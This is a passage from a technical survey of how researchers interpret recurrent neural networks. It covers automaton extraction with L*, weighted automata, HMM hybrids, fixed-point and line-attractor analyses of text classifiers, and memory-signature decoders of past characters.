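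Theory also gives a reason to expect clusters. In 1996, Mike Casey proved that a recurrent network that robustly learns a language defined by a finite automaton must organise its states to match that automaton, as Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) recount in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*.

The hard part is deciding how finely to divide the states. In 1996, Christian Omlin and Giles cut each unit's range into equal intervals. Two intervals per unit give 256 possible regions for their 8-unit networks, but about 10^15 for a 50-unit network. Other researchers used k-means, a clustering method that requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. If that number is too small, k-means merges states that the network distinguishes.

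Jacobsson's 2005 review surveys these methods. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) write that the methods differ mainly in how they divide up the states. They also point out that the methods share a weakness, because the researcher fixes the division before extraction starts and the method cannot detect when it is too coarse.

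### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues used the network's answers to queries to determine how many states the automaton needs. Their method uses L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns an unknown automaton through two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether the unknown automaton accepts a given string. An *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a string that only one of the two automata accepts.

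In the parity example, suppose the network accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. The learner queries it on the empty string (rejected), "0" (rejected) and "1" (accepted). Because the network rejects the empty string but accepts "1", the two strings must lead to different states. The learner then queries "10" (accepted) and "11" (rejected). Both results match existing states, so after five queries it proposes the two-state machine. If that machine were wrong, a counterexample would give the learner a new ending that produces different results when added to two strings it had wrongly treated as equivalent.

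One can answer a membership query by feeding the string to the network and reading the output. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can check infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by dividing the network's state space into regions, starting with a single region. They feed the same symbols to the network and the proposed automaton, and note which region corresponds to which automaton state.

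Two kinds of conflict can arise. The network and the automaton may disagree about a string, which is then a counterexample, or one region may correspond to two automaton states. In the second case, because L* always proposes a minimal automaton, there must be some ending that is accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues add that ending to the strings that led to the region and run them through the network. If the network's output differs from the automaton's on any of these strings, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also distinguishes the two states, so the region is too coarse, and they train a small classifier to split it.

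This procedure never returns a false counterexample, so every state in the extracted automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. However, if the search finds no conflict, the automaton and the network may still differ on some string that the search did not reach.

Weiss and colleagues first tried the method on GRUs trained on the Tomita grammars, a benchmark of seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. It recovered the correct automaton for each in under two seconds. They then trained nine GRUs on random languages over a three-letter alphabet, each with a smallest automaton of 10 states. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and one had 155. On strings of up to 1,000 letters, the automata agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average. LSTMs gave similar results, except that agreement averaged only about 93% for those with 500 units per layer.

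The older equal-interval method did much worse on the same GRUs. It had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and it had often produced over 60,000 states that covered almost none of the long strings.

### Errors behind perfect test scores

The counterexamples were as informative as the automata. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but the search quickly found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling, also run for 400 seconds, found no errors. The search never produced a useful automaton for this network. It proposed one with 134 states, whose agreement with the network was close to random.

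Two other networks with perfect training and test scores also had errors:

| Task | Network | String wrongly accepted | States in last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | LSTM | aca11 | 118 |
| Simple lists in square brackets, with items separated by commas | GRU | [[,] | 441 |

In the digit task, the learner proposed an automaton for exactly the intended language after 9.5 seconds. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network also accepted "aca11", which is outside that language. If the search had stopped earlier, the extracted automaton would have described the intended language rather than the network's behavior. A small, sensible automaton is therefore weak evidence about a network until someone has searched hard for strings on which the two disagree. The final automaton had 118 states and matched the network on over 99.9%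 of sampled strings, but it is much harder to read.

Another limit is that no finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, because each further level of nesting needs extra states. For a GRU and an LSTM trained on this task, each counterexample extended the extracted automaton by one level. After 400 seconds, the automata handled parentheses nested up to eight deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When random sampling replaced the search for counterexamples, the automata reached a depth of only two or three, and k-means with up to 100 clusters did not learn any depth correctly. A person might describe such a network more simply as a counter, but L* can only produce finite automata.

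### Larger alphabets and real words

All these languages have small alphabets and exact rules. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extended extraction to very large or infinite alphabets, such as vectors of real numbers, though it too used networks trained on the Tomita grammars for comparison.

Ginn and colleagues used real linguistic data to extract *transducers*, automata that also write an output symbol at each step, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". They chose plain recurrent networks over LSTMs and GRUs because earlier studies had found it much harder to extract accurate automata from gated networks. They also penalised large weights in the state update, which encourages states to settle near a few fixed points. After training, they clustered the states with k-means and split any cluster whose transitions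 conflicted, a step based on the work of Weiss and colleagues.

Some extracted transducers inflected new words as accurately as ones that linguistics students had built by hand (86.5% for Cebuano and 93.8% for Tajik). Building one by hand takes an expert about forty hours. But the extracted transducer for Cebuano was harder to read than the handmade one because it had 280 states instead of 30.

Predicting pronunciation from spelling went much worse, with 20.0% accuracy for French and 5.7% for Korean. One reason is that the networks processed words from left to right and had to output a sound for each letter before receiving the next ones. In English, the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "cent" sound different because different letters follow. All these figures measure how well the transducers do the task, which was the aim, and not how closely they match the networks.

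Automata are harder to extract from networks that classify ordinary text, because the vocabulary is large. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted automata from an LSTM that sorts news titles into seven categories. The titles contain 205,927 words in total, drawn from a vocabulary of 20,317. An automaton with 40 states needs a rule for each pair of state and word, which makes over 800,000 rules. Even if every word occurrence in the data revealed a new rule, about three quarters of the rules would still be missing. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about half of the words in the vocabulary occur no more than twice.

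### Weighted automata

Wei and colleagues used *weighted* automata, which can be in several states at once to different degrees. The current condition of such an automaton is a row of numbers, one for each state. Every symbol has its own matrix, and reading the symbol multiplies the row by that matrix. A final column of numbers turns the result into an output:

```
output = start · M_1 · M_2 · … · M_n · final
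```

Here M_1 is the matrix for the first symbol, M_2 for the second, and so on. The parity machine is a special case. Its row starts as (1, 0), meaning fully "even", the matrix for 0 changes nothing, and the matrix for 1 swaps the two numbers. If a 1 instead switched states with a weight of only 0.9, the row would be (0.1, 0.9) after one 1 and (0.82, 0.18) after two. A weighted automaton can therefore imitate a network's probabilities as well as its final decisions.

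Wei and colleagues built the automaton's states by clustering the LSTM's output probabilities after each word, rather than its hidden states. This gives every state a clear meaning, such as "probably sport", but it also discards information. If the network has just read "not" and its output has not yet changed, the automaton cannot record that a negation is pending.

They filled in the missing rules with guesses. For an unseen pair of state and word, the automaton combines the word's effects in similar states with some chance of staying in its current state. They then added a chance of staying in the same state at every word, to preserve older context. Finally, they extracted rules from extra sentences made by replacing some words with synonyms or a marker for unknown words. The table shows how often the automaton's decision matched the LSTM's on test data, for both the news-title LSTM and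 one that detects toxic comments.

| Rules for unseen pairs | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 26% | 57% |
| Equal weight for every state | 60% | 86% |
| Guesses from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| Guesses, plus a chance of staying put at every word | 82% | 92% |
| The same, plus extra sentences | 84% | 94% |

The final figures are high, but the first three rows show that much of the agreement comes from rules that the LSTM had never been observed to follow. On news titles, these rules raised agreement from 26% to 80%. The automaton is also far too large to read, since it has a 40-by-40 matrix for each of 20,317 words, or over 32 million numbers in total. Wei and colleagues therefore compared the matrices with one another, because the LSTM treats words with similar matrices alike in this task.

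In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) extended the query method to weighted automata. They trained two-layer LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with outputs between 0 and 1, then extracted new automata from the LSTMs. In the simpler of two settings, one version of their method had a mean squared error of 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02. The extracted automata had up to a few times as many states as the originals and ran about 1,300 times faster than the LSTMs.

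This was a favourable test because a weighted automaton had generated the training data. Okudono and colleagues extracted automata from an LSTM trained to measure the depth of balanced parentheses, a task no weighted automaton can do in general, and these automata worked only to a depth of one or two.

A weighted automaton can match a network exactly if and only if the network's Hankel matrix has finite rank. This matrix is a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, and each cell holds the network's output for the combined string. Its rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. For parity, the rank is finite because the table has only two different rows, one for beginnings with an even number of 1s and one for those with an odd number. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks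 and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) explains this result and the *spectral learning* method based on it, which builds the automaton from part of the table.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) applies the method to language models by first converting a Transformer into a recurrent network. It limits the table to beginnings and endings shorter than a chosen length and runs the network on every combination. The number of strings grows exponentially with that length, and the vocabulary of the news titles allows over 400 million two-word beginnings.

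### Hybrids with hidden Markov models

Researchers can also build a readable part into the model from the start instead of extracting rules afterwards. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, combined LSTMs with hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves at random among a few states with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own probabilities for producing each character. People can often work out what a state stands for from the characters it tends to produce.

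They first tried fitting an HMM to the state vectors of a trained LSTM. On Shakespeare's text, this 20-state HMM had a next-character cross-entropy of 2.74, worse than the 2.50 of a 20-state HMM trained directly on the text, so it had evidently lost most of what made the LSTM useful.

In their main design, they trained an HMM on the text first, then trained a small LSTM alongside it. The output layer received both the LSTM's hidden state and the HMM's state probabilities, so the LSTM only had to supply what the HMM missed. The table gives the cross-entropy on Linux source code (lower is better). Alone, HMMs with 10 and 20 states scored 2.76 and 2.55.

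| LSTM units | LSTM alone | With 10-state HMM | With 20-state HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.54 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.07 |
| 15 | 2.03 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.85 |

The HMM improves a 5-unit LSTM considerably but barely helps a 20-unit one. Part of the improvement comes from the extra parameters. On Shakespeare, a 5-unit hybrid with 2,165 parameters scored 2.26, while a plain 10-unit LSTM with 2,130 parameters scored 2.23.

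Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text by HMM state and by clusters of LSTM states to see what each part had learned. On the Linux code, the HMM separated the spaces in comments and indentation from other spaces. The LSTM's clusters divided the spaces differently and distinguished opening brackets from closing ones. On Shakespeare, both parts picked out spaces and punctuation, though the LSTM's punctuation cluster left out commas.

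These models are easier to interpret partly because they are tiny. The best hybrid's 1.85 on Linux code is much worse than the 0.840 that Karpathy and colleagues reached with a much larger LSTM on a similar collection. Building a hybrid also doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

### Networks that track part of the state

A network that has not fully learned a task may still follow an exact automaton that is smaller than the task requires. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found this in LSTMs and GRUs that had to track five objects in five places. Each input rearranged the objects, and the network had to name the resulting arrangement every time. Zhang and Li first allowed only rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps. These form the group A5 and give 60 possible arrangements.

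They successfully trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on this task. All six went through a stage of training in which they were right about a third of the time. At this stage, a network tracked the positions of two of the objects but not the arrangement of the other three. Two objects can occupy 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of positions, and each pair leaves three possible arrangements for the rest, which together form a *coset*. Wrong answers fell mainly within the correct coset, as one would expect if the network identified the coset and picked one of its members at random.

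At this stage, the network works like an automaton with 20 states instead of 60. The automaton is consistent because the new positions of the two objects depend only on their old positions and the current input. All six networks later learned to track the full arrangement almost perfectly, although one LSTM then lost the ability. When Zhang and Li allowed all 120 arrangements of five objects, one LSTM narrowed the possibilities to 24, then 6, then 2, before it tracked the arrangement exactly. The parity network of van Rossem and Saxe developed in the opposite direction, from too many states to fewer.

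Accuracy and errors show which coset a network's answers follow, but not where the network stores it. To locate it, Zhang and Li ran a network on two different sequences, a donor and a recipient. Partway through the recipient, they replaced the state of one recurrent layer with the donor's, then continued with the recipient's remaining inputs. If that layer carries the coset, later answers should follow from the donor's positions.

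To narrow down the replacement, they then averaged the layer's state vectors for each of the 20 cosets and looked for the directions along which these averages differ. Three directions were enough in four of the networks, and two LSTMs needed seven. Replacing only those directions made the answers follow the donor's coset 90.0–99.9% of the time over the next 50 steps, within 2.5 percentage points of replacing the whole layer. When they replaced everything except those directions, the answers still followed the recipient's coset 89.1–99.9% of the time. A few directions therefore carry nearly all the information about the coset that the network uses. The extraction methods above do not test this, since they involve only observing a network's states and answers.

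Zhang and Li surveyed standard Transformers and found no cosets of this kind. The models learned only partial summaries that can be computed for separate stretches of input and then combined. The positions of two objects cannot be summarized this way. Suppose the first stretch moves the objects from places 1 and 2 to places 4 and 5. Where they go next depends on what the second stretch does to places 4 and 5, but a summary of what it does to places 1 and 2 does not include that. A recurrent network can avoid the problem because it updates its summary one input at a time.

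Zhang and Li could average the states by coset because they knew every possible arrangement in advance, and no such list exists for a network trained on ordinary text. In this task, the 20 averages in each of the four networks that needed three directions lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with 12 five-sided faces. Each input moved the averages between corners in a way that closely matched a rotation of the solid. The states for individual sequences varied around these averages and rotated less neatly.

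## Describing the state as a dynamical system

Zhang and Li could list in advance what a network must track. Researchers who cannot do this can instead study how the network's state changes as it reads a text. They treat the state as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the state, and the point moves along a path as the network reads. Researchers may be able to work out the computation from the shape of these paths, even if they cannot interpret any single unit.

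### Finding where the state stands still

The whole update is one function, h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t), where h includes the cell state for an LSTM. A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged for a given input, usually a vector of zeros representing no input. After a small push, the state returns to a stable fixed point but moves away from an unstable one. A *saddle point* attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others.

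Running a network until it settles finds only the stable points. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds the others too. It minimises half the squared length of one step:

```
q(h) = ½ · |F(h, 0) − h|²
```

They worked in continuous time, but later studies of text use this one-step form. The search starts from many states that the network visited while doing its task. It adjusts each one by gradient descent, with the weights fixed, until q reaches zero or stops falling. It also finds *slow points*, where q is tiny but not zero. These matter because a network that reads 100 words needs to hold a value for only 100 steps. In a GRU, one step changes h by z · (h_new − h), so a unit does not change if its candidate equals its present value or its update gate is closed.

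Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a plain recurrent network with 1,000 units that stored three bits, each set to +1 or −1 by brief input pulses. It found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Another 16 were saddle points with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the state came closer to a saddle point and finally crossed to the next stable point. The network therefore works much like a finite automaton with eight states, although nobody chose that number beforehand. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) turns such results into graphs by starting a network 100 times near each fixed point and recording where it goes.

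A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which could take any value. It had only two true fixed points but also a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The state's position on the sheet stored the values of both pulses.

### Reading memory from eigenvalues

Close to a fixed point, a linear approximation describes how the state moves:

```
Δh_t ≈ J · Δh_{t−1} + K · x_t
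```

Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point. The recurrent Jacobian J contains the partial derivatives of each component of the new state with respect to each component of the old one, and K contains the partial derivatives with respect to the input. Gradient saliency uses the same first-order expansion, but applies it to a class score instead of a single state update.

An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. After k steps without input, λ^k of a push in that direction remains. The time constant is the number of steps after which about 37% is left:

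```
τ = 1 / |ln |λ||
```

An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a memory time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives 99.5. If |λ| is above 1, a small push to the state grows. Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate as it shrinks or grows.

The arithmetic is the same as for a forget gate, but it applies to a direction that may combine hundreds of units. For example, two units could have the update

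```
J = | 0.745  0.245 |
    | 0.245  0.745 |
```

The eigenvalue is 0.99 for the direction (1, 1) and 0.5 for (1, −1). If an input raises the first unit by 1, both units are at about 0.45 ten steps later. Their sum has kept 90% of its value and still gives the size of the input, but their difference has almost vanished, so which unit received the input can no longer be told from the state.

### A line of fixed points in sentiment classifiers

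Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied this analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, plain recurrent networks and update-gate networks, a simpler relative of the GRU. For comparison, they fitted a bag-of-words model, a logistic regression that ignores word order. The table gives test accuracy.

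| Model | Yelp | IMDb | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Plain recurrent | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update-gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

Their main example was the LSTM trained on Yelp. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in its state over 1,000 test reviews, far fewer than were needed before training. The researchers found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve aligned with the output weights. The state's position along the curve therefore largely determines the prediction. When they started the network from a random visited state and gave it no input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps.

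This arrangement is a *line attractor*. The state soon returns to the line if pushed off it, but stays at its new position if pushed along it. The eigenvalues fit this description, with a time constant of about 1,000 words for the slowest direction, about 100 for the next two, and less for the rest. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can carry information from its beginning to its end.

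To see what moves the state along the line, the team calculated the push K · x for individual words. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way, negative words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. Only part of each push lasts. For the slowest direction, the effect of a word k steps later is

```
λ^k · (ℓ · K x) · r
```

The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of the push goes into the slow direction. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which that part is stored, and it lined up closely with the line of fixed points. Because λ is close to 1, a word's effect hardly depends on how early it appeared. Nearly all the networks worked mainly by adding up positive and negative words.

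Using the fixed point nearest to the current state, the linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of around 10%. This error is relative to the length of the whole state vector, not the size of the step, so even a poor prediction of the step would have a small error if the word barely moved the state.

The errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. A linear update can therefore classify reviews nearly as well as the LSTM, and the poor result comes from errors in approximating this particular network.

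The team found much the same mechanism across architectures and datasets, although the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. This agreement is less surprising given that the bag-of-words model beat all four networks on IMDb. A network could do well there by counting words, and doing anything more would have helped little. On Yelp, the gated networks were 1.7 to 2.5 points more accurate than the bag-of-words model, and a line attractor alone cannot explain that improvement.

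### How "not" moves the state off the line

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the source of this advantage. Shuffling the words of each Yelp review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model, so the GRU had evidently been using word order.

They first trained a GRU on an artificial language in which "good" counts as +1 and "bad" as −1, "extremely" doubles the next word, and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network had a line attractor, and the two modifiers pushed the state away from the line. The matrix K depends on the state, so the same word has a different effect off the line. "Good" changed the output by +1 when the state was on the line, by +2 after "extremely", and by −1 after "not".

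To find modifiers in the GRU trained on Yelp, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed K. Words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". After a modifier, the state took 5 to 10 words to return to the line. Two directions, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the states that modifiers produced. Negations and intensifiers lay in different parts of the plane spanned by these directions.

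A modifier's effect differs from one following word to the next, so a single attribution score for "not" cannot capture it.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also tested whether the network depends on these directions. At every step, they removed the state's component in a three-dimensional version of the modifier space. The GRU then treated "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" much like "awesome", but still added up ordinary positive and negative words. Its accuracy fell about as much as it had with shuffled text. Removing three random directions made almost no difference.

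As a further check, they added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model. Each of 400 modifiers switched on extra word weights whose influence faded exponentially, and the model could also weight words differently near the start and end of a review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%. The GRU reached 95.84%, so this readable model recovered about 90% of the GRU's advantage over the original bag-of-words model.

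The adjustment for the start of a review came from the finding that the GRU's initial state lies off the line, in a position that has the same effect as an intensifier. The first words therefore count for more. Removing this effect reduced test accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

### More classes and shorter texts

One line is not enough for more than two classes. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, found that networks sorting news into three topics kept their states near a triangle of approximate fixed points, with a corner for each topic. A word like "football" moved the state towards the sports corner, and most words hardly moved it. With four topics, the states lay near a tetrahedron. In general, N exclusive classes need N − 1 dimensions, because only the differences between the class scores affect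 the choice.

The labels also affect the shape. For five-star ratings, the network needed only two dimensions, roughly one for how positive a word is and one for how strong it is. When a text could have either, both or neither of two emotion labels, the network had to track two independent quantities. In an artificial version of this task, the fixed points formed a square.

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, tested these ideas on SNIPS, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, such as for the weather or music. It has seven intents of about equal size, so the earlier results suggest six dimensions. In networks with 20 units, four dimensions were enough to cover 95% of the variation for a GRU or a plain network, and five for an LSTM. Each request moved the state outwards from its starting point, and the final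 states formed a compact cluster for each intent.

The fixed points did not match the intents one to one, possibly because a network that must answer after a short request may not need to reach a stable point. A GRU with 10 units had five stable points and seven saddle points, and one with 16 units had three stable points and four saddle points. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues analysed fixed points only for zero input, so it is still unclear how words move the state among them.

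They then trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of flight enquiries in which about 74% of the examples have the same intent. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but the network failed on some rare intents. To explain this, they measured how well each intent's final states were separated from those of other intents (on a scale from −1 to 1) and how closely the output weights pointed at the centre of the intent's own states (1 is perfect).

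| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

For flight numbers, the network grouped the requests well, but its output weights did not align with that group. For meals, both the grouping and the alignment were poor. Separating these faults is useful because they might need different repairs, but the rare intents have only a handful of test examples each. The method can also miss errors. For "quantity", both measures look good and the network found all three true cases, but it also gave this label to about five other requests.

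### Imitating a random process

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) fed noise into plain recurrent networks and trained them to produce random sequences of symbols with the same statistics as a hidden Markov model. One might expect these networks to have a stable fixed point for each of the model's states, as in the three-bit network.

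Every network settled at one fixed point when it received no noise. With noise, the state circled along closed paths, lingering in slow regions, each with its own output probabilities, and crossing quickly between them. Linearising around the fixed point explained little of this, because the important movement happened away from that point. Torre and colleagues therefore ran the network repeatedly from many positions and measured how many steps the most likely symbol took to change. It took over eight steps in the slow regions and under two during a crossing.

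In a network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units started the crossings between regions, one group for each direction. About 70 other units accumulated the noise and drove these six. When the researchers silenced the six units, the state stayed in its region, and when they doubled the units' activity, the state overshot the next region. These interventions are stronger evidence than the paths alone, though LSTMs and GRUs might solve the task differently.

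### Changing inputs and larger tasks

A network that reads text applies a different function to its state at each step, because the function depends on the word being read. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) treats such a network as a sequence of maps instead of one fixed system. A state that stays constant with no input may change when a word arrives. The fixed-system analysis suits sentiment classifiers because most words barely change their states.

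Researchers can also compute fixed points separately for each input. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) did this throughout training. At first, each symbol had a single stable fixed point. As training continued, the largest eigenvalue at these points grew past 1 in absolute value, and the state began to oscillate around them while the symbol stayed the same. This method would need 20,000 searches for a vocabulary of 20,000 words, and ordinary text rarely repeats a word long enough for the state to approach that word's fixed point.

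Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, tried to make the linear description more reliable by training it together with the network. The description switches between linear approximations as the state moves, and an additional trained function locates the fixed points. They validated the method on two artificial tasks. Like the hybrids with hidden Markov models, this method does not explain an existing network.

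Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether the method would help with higher-dimensional ones. Three stored bits gave eight stable points, so 20 independent bits stored in the same way would give over a million. A search could find only a sample of them, and no two-dimensional picture could show how they are arranged. Aitken and colleagues note that adding up evidence is not enough for language modelling or translation, although it may be part of how networks do them. In such networks, an eigenvalue near 1 would show that some direction can hold information for a long time, but not what that information is.

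Most large language models pose a more basic difficulty because they are Transformers, which do not repeatedly apply the same update to a state of fixed size. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues leave Transformers to future work. The recurrent layers in newer models do have such a state, and in Mamba-2 the update is linear in it, so the factor α gives a time constant directly, without a search for fixed points. But α changes with every token, so a single time constant describes the layer only while its input stays the same.

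## Decoding past inputs from the recurrent state

Researchers can train decoders to identify which past inputs a recurrent state still encodes. Koppula and colleagues did this for character-level language models and plotted the results as memory signatures.

### How to make a memory signature

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained LSTM or GRU and runs it on its training text. After every character, the researcher saves each layer's state, which is the cell state c for an LSTM and the hidden state h for a GRU.

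Each combination of layer and lag then has its own state decoder. The decoder receives only that layer's state at step t and predicts the character that the network read at step t − k, where k is the lag. If the network has just read the "e" in "the", the decoder for lag 1 should output "h" and the decoder for lag 2 should output "t". A network with four layers would need 40 decoders to cover lags 1 to 10.

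Finally, the researcher tests the decoders on text that they have not seen. For a character a and a lag k, the recall accuracy is:

```
recall(a, k) = (times the decoder correctly named a) / (times a stood k steps back)
```

The memory signature is a grid with a column for each character and a row for each lag, and the colour of each cell shows the recall accuracy. To compare whole networks or layers, Koppula's team also averaged the accuracy over the characters, which leaves one value for each lag.

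The decoders were feed-forward networks, and the team tried various sizes and kept the best. Good decoders generally had at least as many parameters as the recurrent layer they decoded. An LSTM layer with 640 units has a 2,560 by 1,280 weight matrix, so a decoder of that size has about 3.3 million parameters, and each lag needs a separate decoder.

The networks were trained on either the complete works of Shakespeare (83,000 text segments) or the *Wall Street Journal* (37,000 segments). The alphabet had 34 symbols, mostly lower-case letters and punctuation, with # standing for any digit.

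Koppula and colleagues divided earlier interpretation methods into three classes. Methods in the first change a network during training to make it easier to interpret, and those in the second trace which inputs or activations contribute to an output. They put memory signatures in the third, with methods such as image inversion, which reconstructs a picture from a network's internal values. The earlier LSTM work they cited included Li's scoring of input words, Karpathy's study of how inputs relate to a language model's outputs, and Murdoch and Szlam's rule extraction. They wrongly described the rule extraction as converting language-model LSTMs into rule-based classifiers. Murdoch and Szlam's LSTMs classified reviews by sentiment and answered questions about films. A sentiment classifier can discard a word's spelling once it has encoded the word as positive, but a character-level language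 model needs the spelling to predict the next letter.

### State size, depth and retraining

Koppula and colleagues show recall accuracy only as colours, so their results are mostly comparisons. Recall fell steadily as the lag increased. It rose with state size, which they varied from 80 to 640 units in one-layer networks trained on the newspaper. Perplexity fell by 15% over the same range. GRUs had slightly worse recall than LSTMs of the same size, possibly because they have fewer parameters.

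The lower perplexity may not be due to the better memory, because the larger networks could also learn more about English. A layer with eight times as many units has about 64 times as many weights.

In networks with four layers of 320 units, recall fell from each layer to the next, though the encoder of a speech recogniser showed the opposite trend. Deeper layers may discard individual characters, or they may keep them in a form that is harder to decode. Doubling the depth of the decoders for layers 3 and 4 improved recall by less than 5%, which suggests that much of the drop comes from discarded characters, although a different kind of decoder might do better.

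The team then retrained the Shakespeare LSTM on 5% of the newspaper text and tested it on the newspaper:

| Training text | Perplexity on the newspaper |
|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 6.791 |
| Shakespeare, then 5% of the newspaper text | 4.110 |
| Newspaper | 3.443 |

After training on a small amount of new text, the network was four times closer to the newspaper network (a difference of 0.667) than to its earlier version (2.681). Its memory signature also changed. Like the newspaper network, it now recalled "k", "l" and "m" weakly, and recalled "b", "c" and "u" less well than before. Koppula's team concluded that signatures are a strong visual indicator of how similar two models are.

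They judged this resemblance by eye and do not state clearly which text supplied the states for each signature. If the first signature came from Shakespeare's text and the other two from the newspaper, part of the resemblance would reflect the text and not the networks.

Another chart compares a GRU with a 5-gram model, which predicts each character from the four before it. The two differed strongly in which characters they recalled, and the team connects this with earlier findings that combining n-gram and recurrent models improves predictions. Some of the difference follows from the 5-gram model's design. When the model uses its full context, it has the last four characters exactly, so no network can beat it at lags 1 to 3, but characters at longer lags can only be guessed.

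The team also examined *factorised kernels*, a technique for adapting one network to several kinds of text. The weight matrix is a sum of a base matrix and many simple ones:

```
W = W_base + λ_1 · W_1 + λ_2 · W_2 + … + λ_n · W_n
```

Each λ is the frequency of one pair of characters in the text, so 34 symbols give 34² = 1,156 simple matrices. The base matrix accounted for most of the recall. Five of the others, chosen at random, had clearly different signatures, and the characters they recalled seemed related to their pairs. Koppula and colleagues took this as evidence that the matrices learn different things. They suggested removing those that recall characters unnecessary for the target text, but did not report trying this. Five random matrices would probably also have different signatures, so the comparison needs an untrained control.

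Surprisingly, how well a network remembered a character correlated poorly with how well it predicted that character. A GRU trained on Shakespeare predicted "q" poorly but had a comparatively strong memory of it, while its memory of "y", which it predicted well, was weak. The characters "k", "e" and the full stop also showed a mismatch.

This makes sense because a rare letter, though hard to predict, is informative once it has appeared. "Q" makes up about 0.12% of letters in English, so seeing one conveys −log₂ 0.0012, or about 9.7 bits, compared with 3 bits for an "e". A "q" also helps predict the letters that follow, because "qu" usually comes before another vowel.

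### What a guesser without memory would score

A decoder can identify a past character correctly even if the state has not stored it, because neighbouring letters in English are correlated. Given only the character that the network has just read, the best guess for the one before it is that character's most common predecessor. Koppula and colleagues do not report how often this guess would be right, but one can estimate it from Peter Norvig's *English Letter Frequency Counts*, which tallies letters and letter pairs in 743.8 billion words from Google Books.

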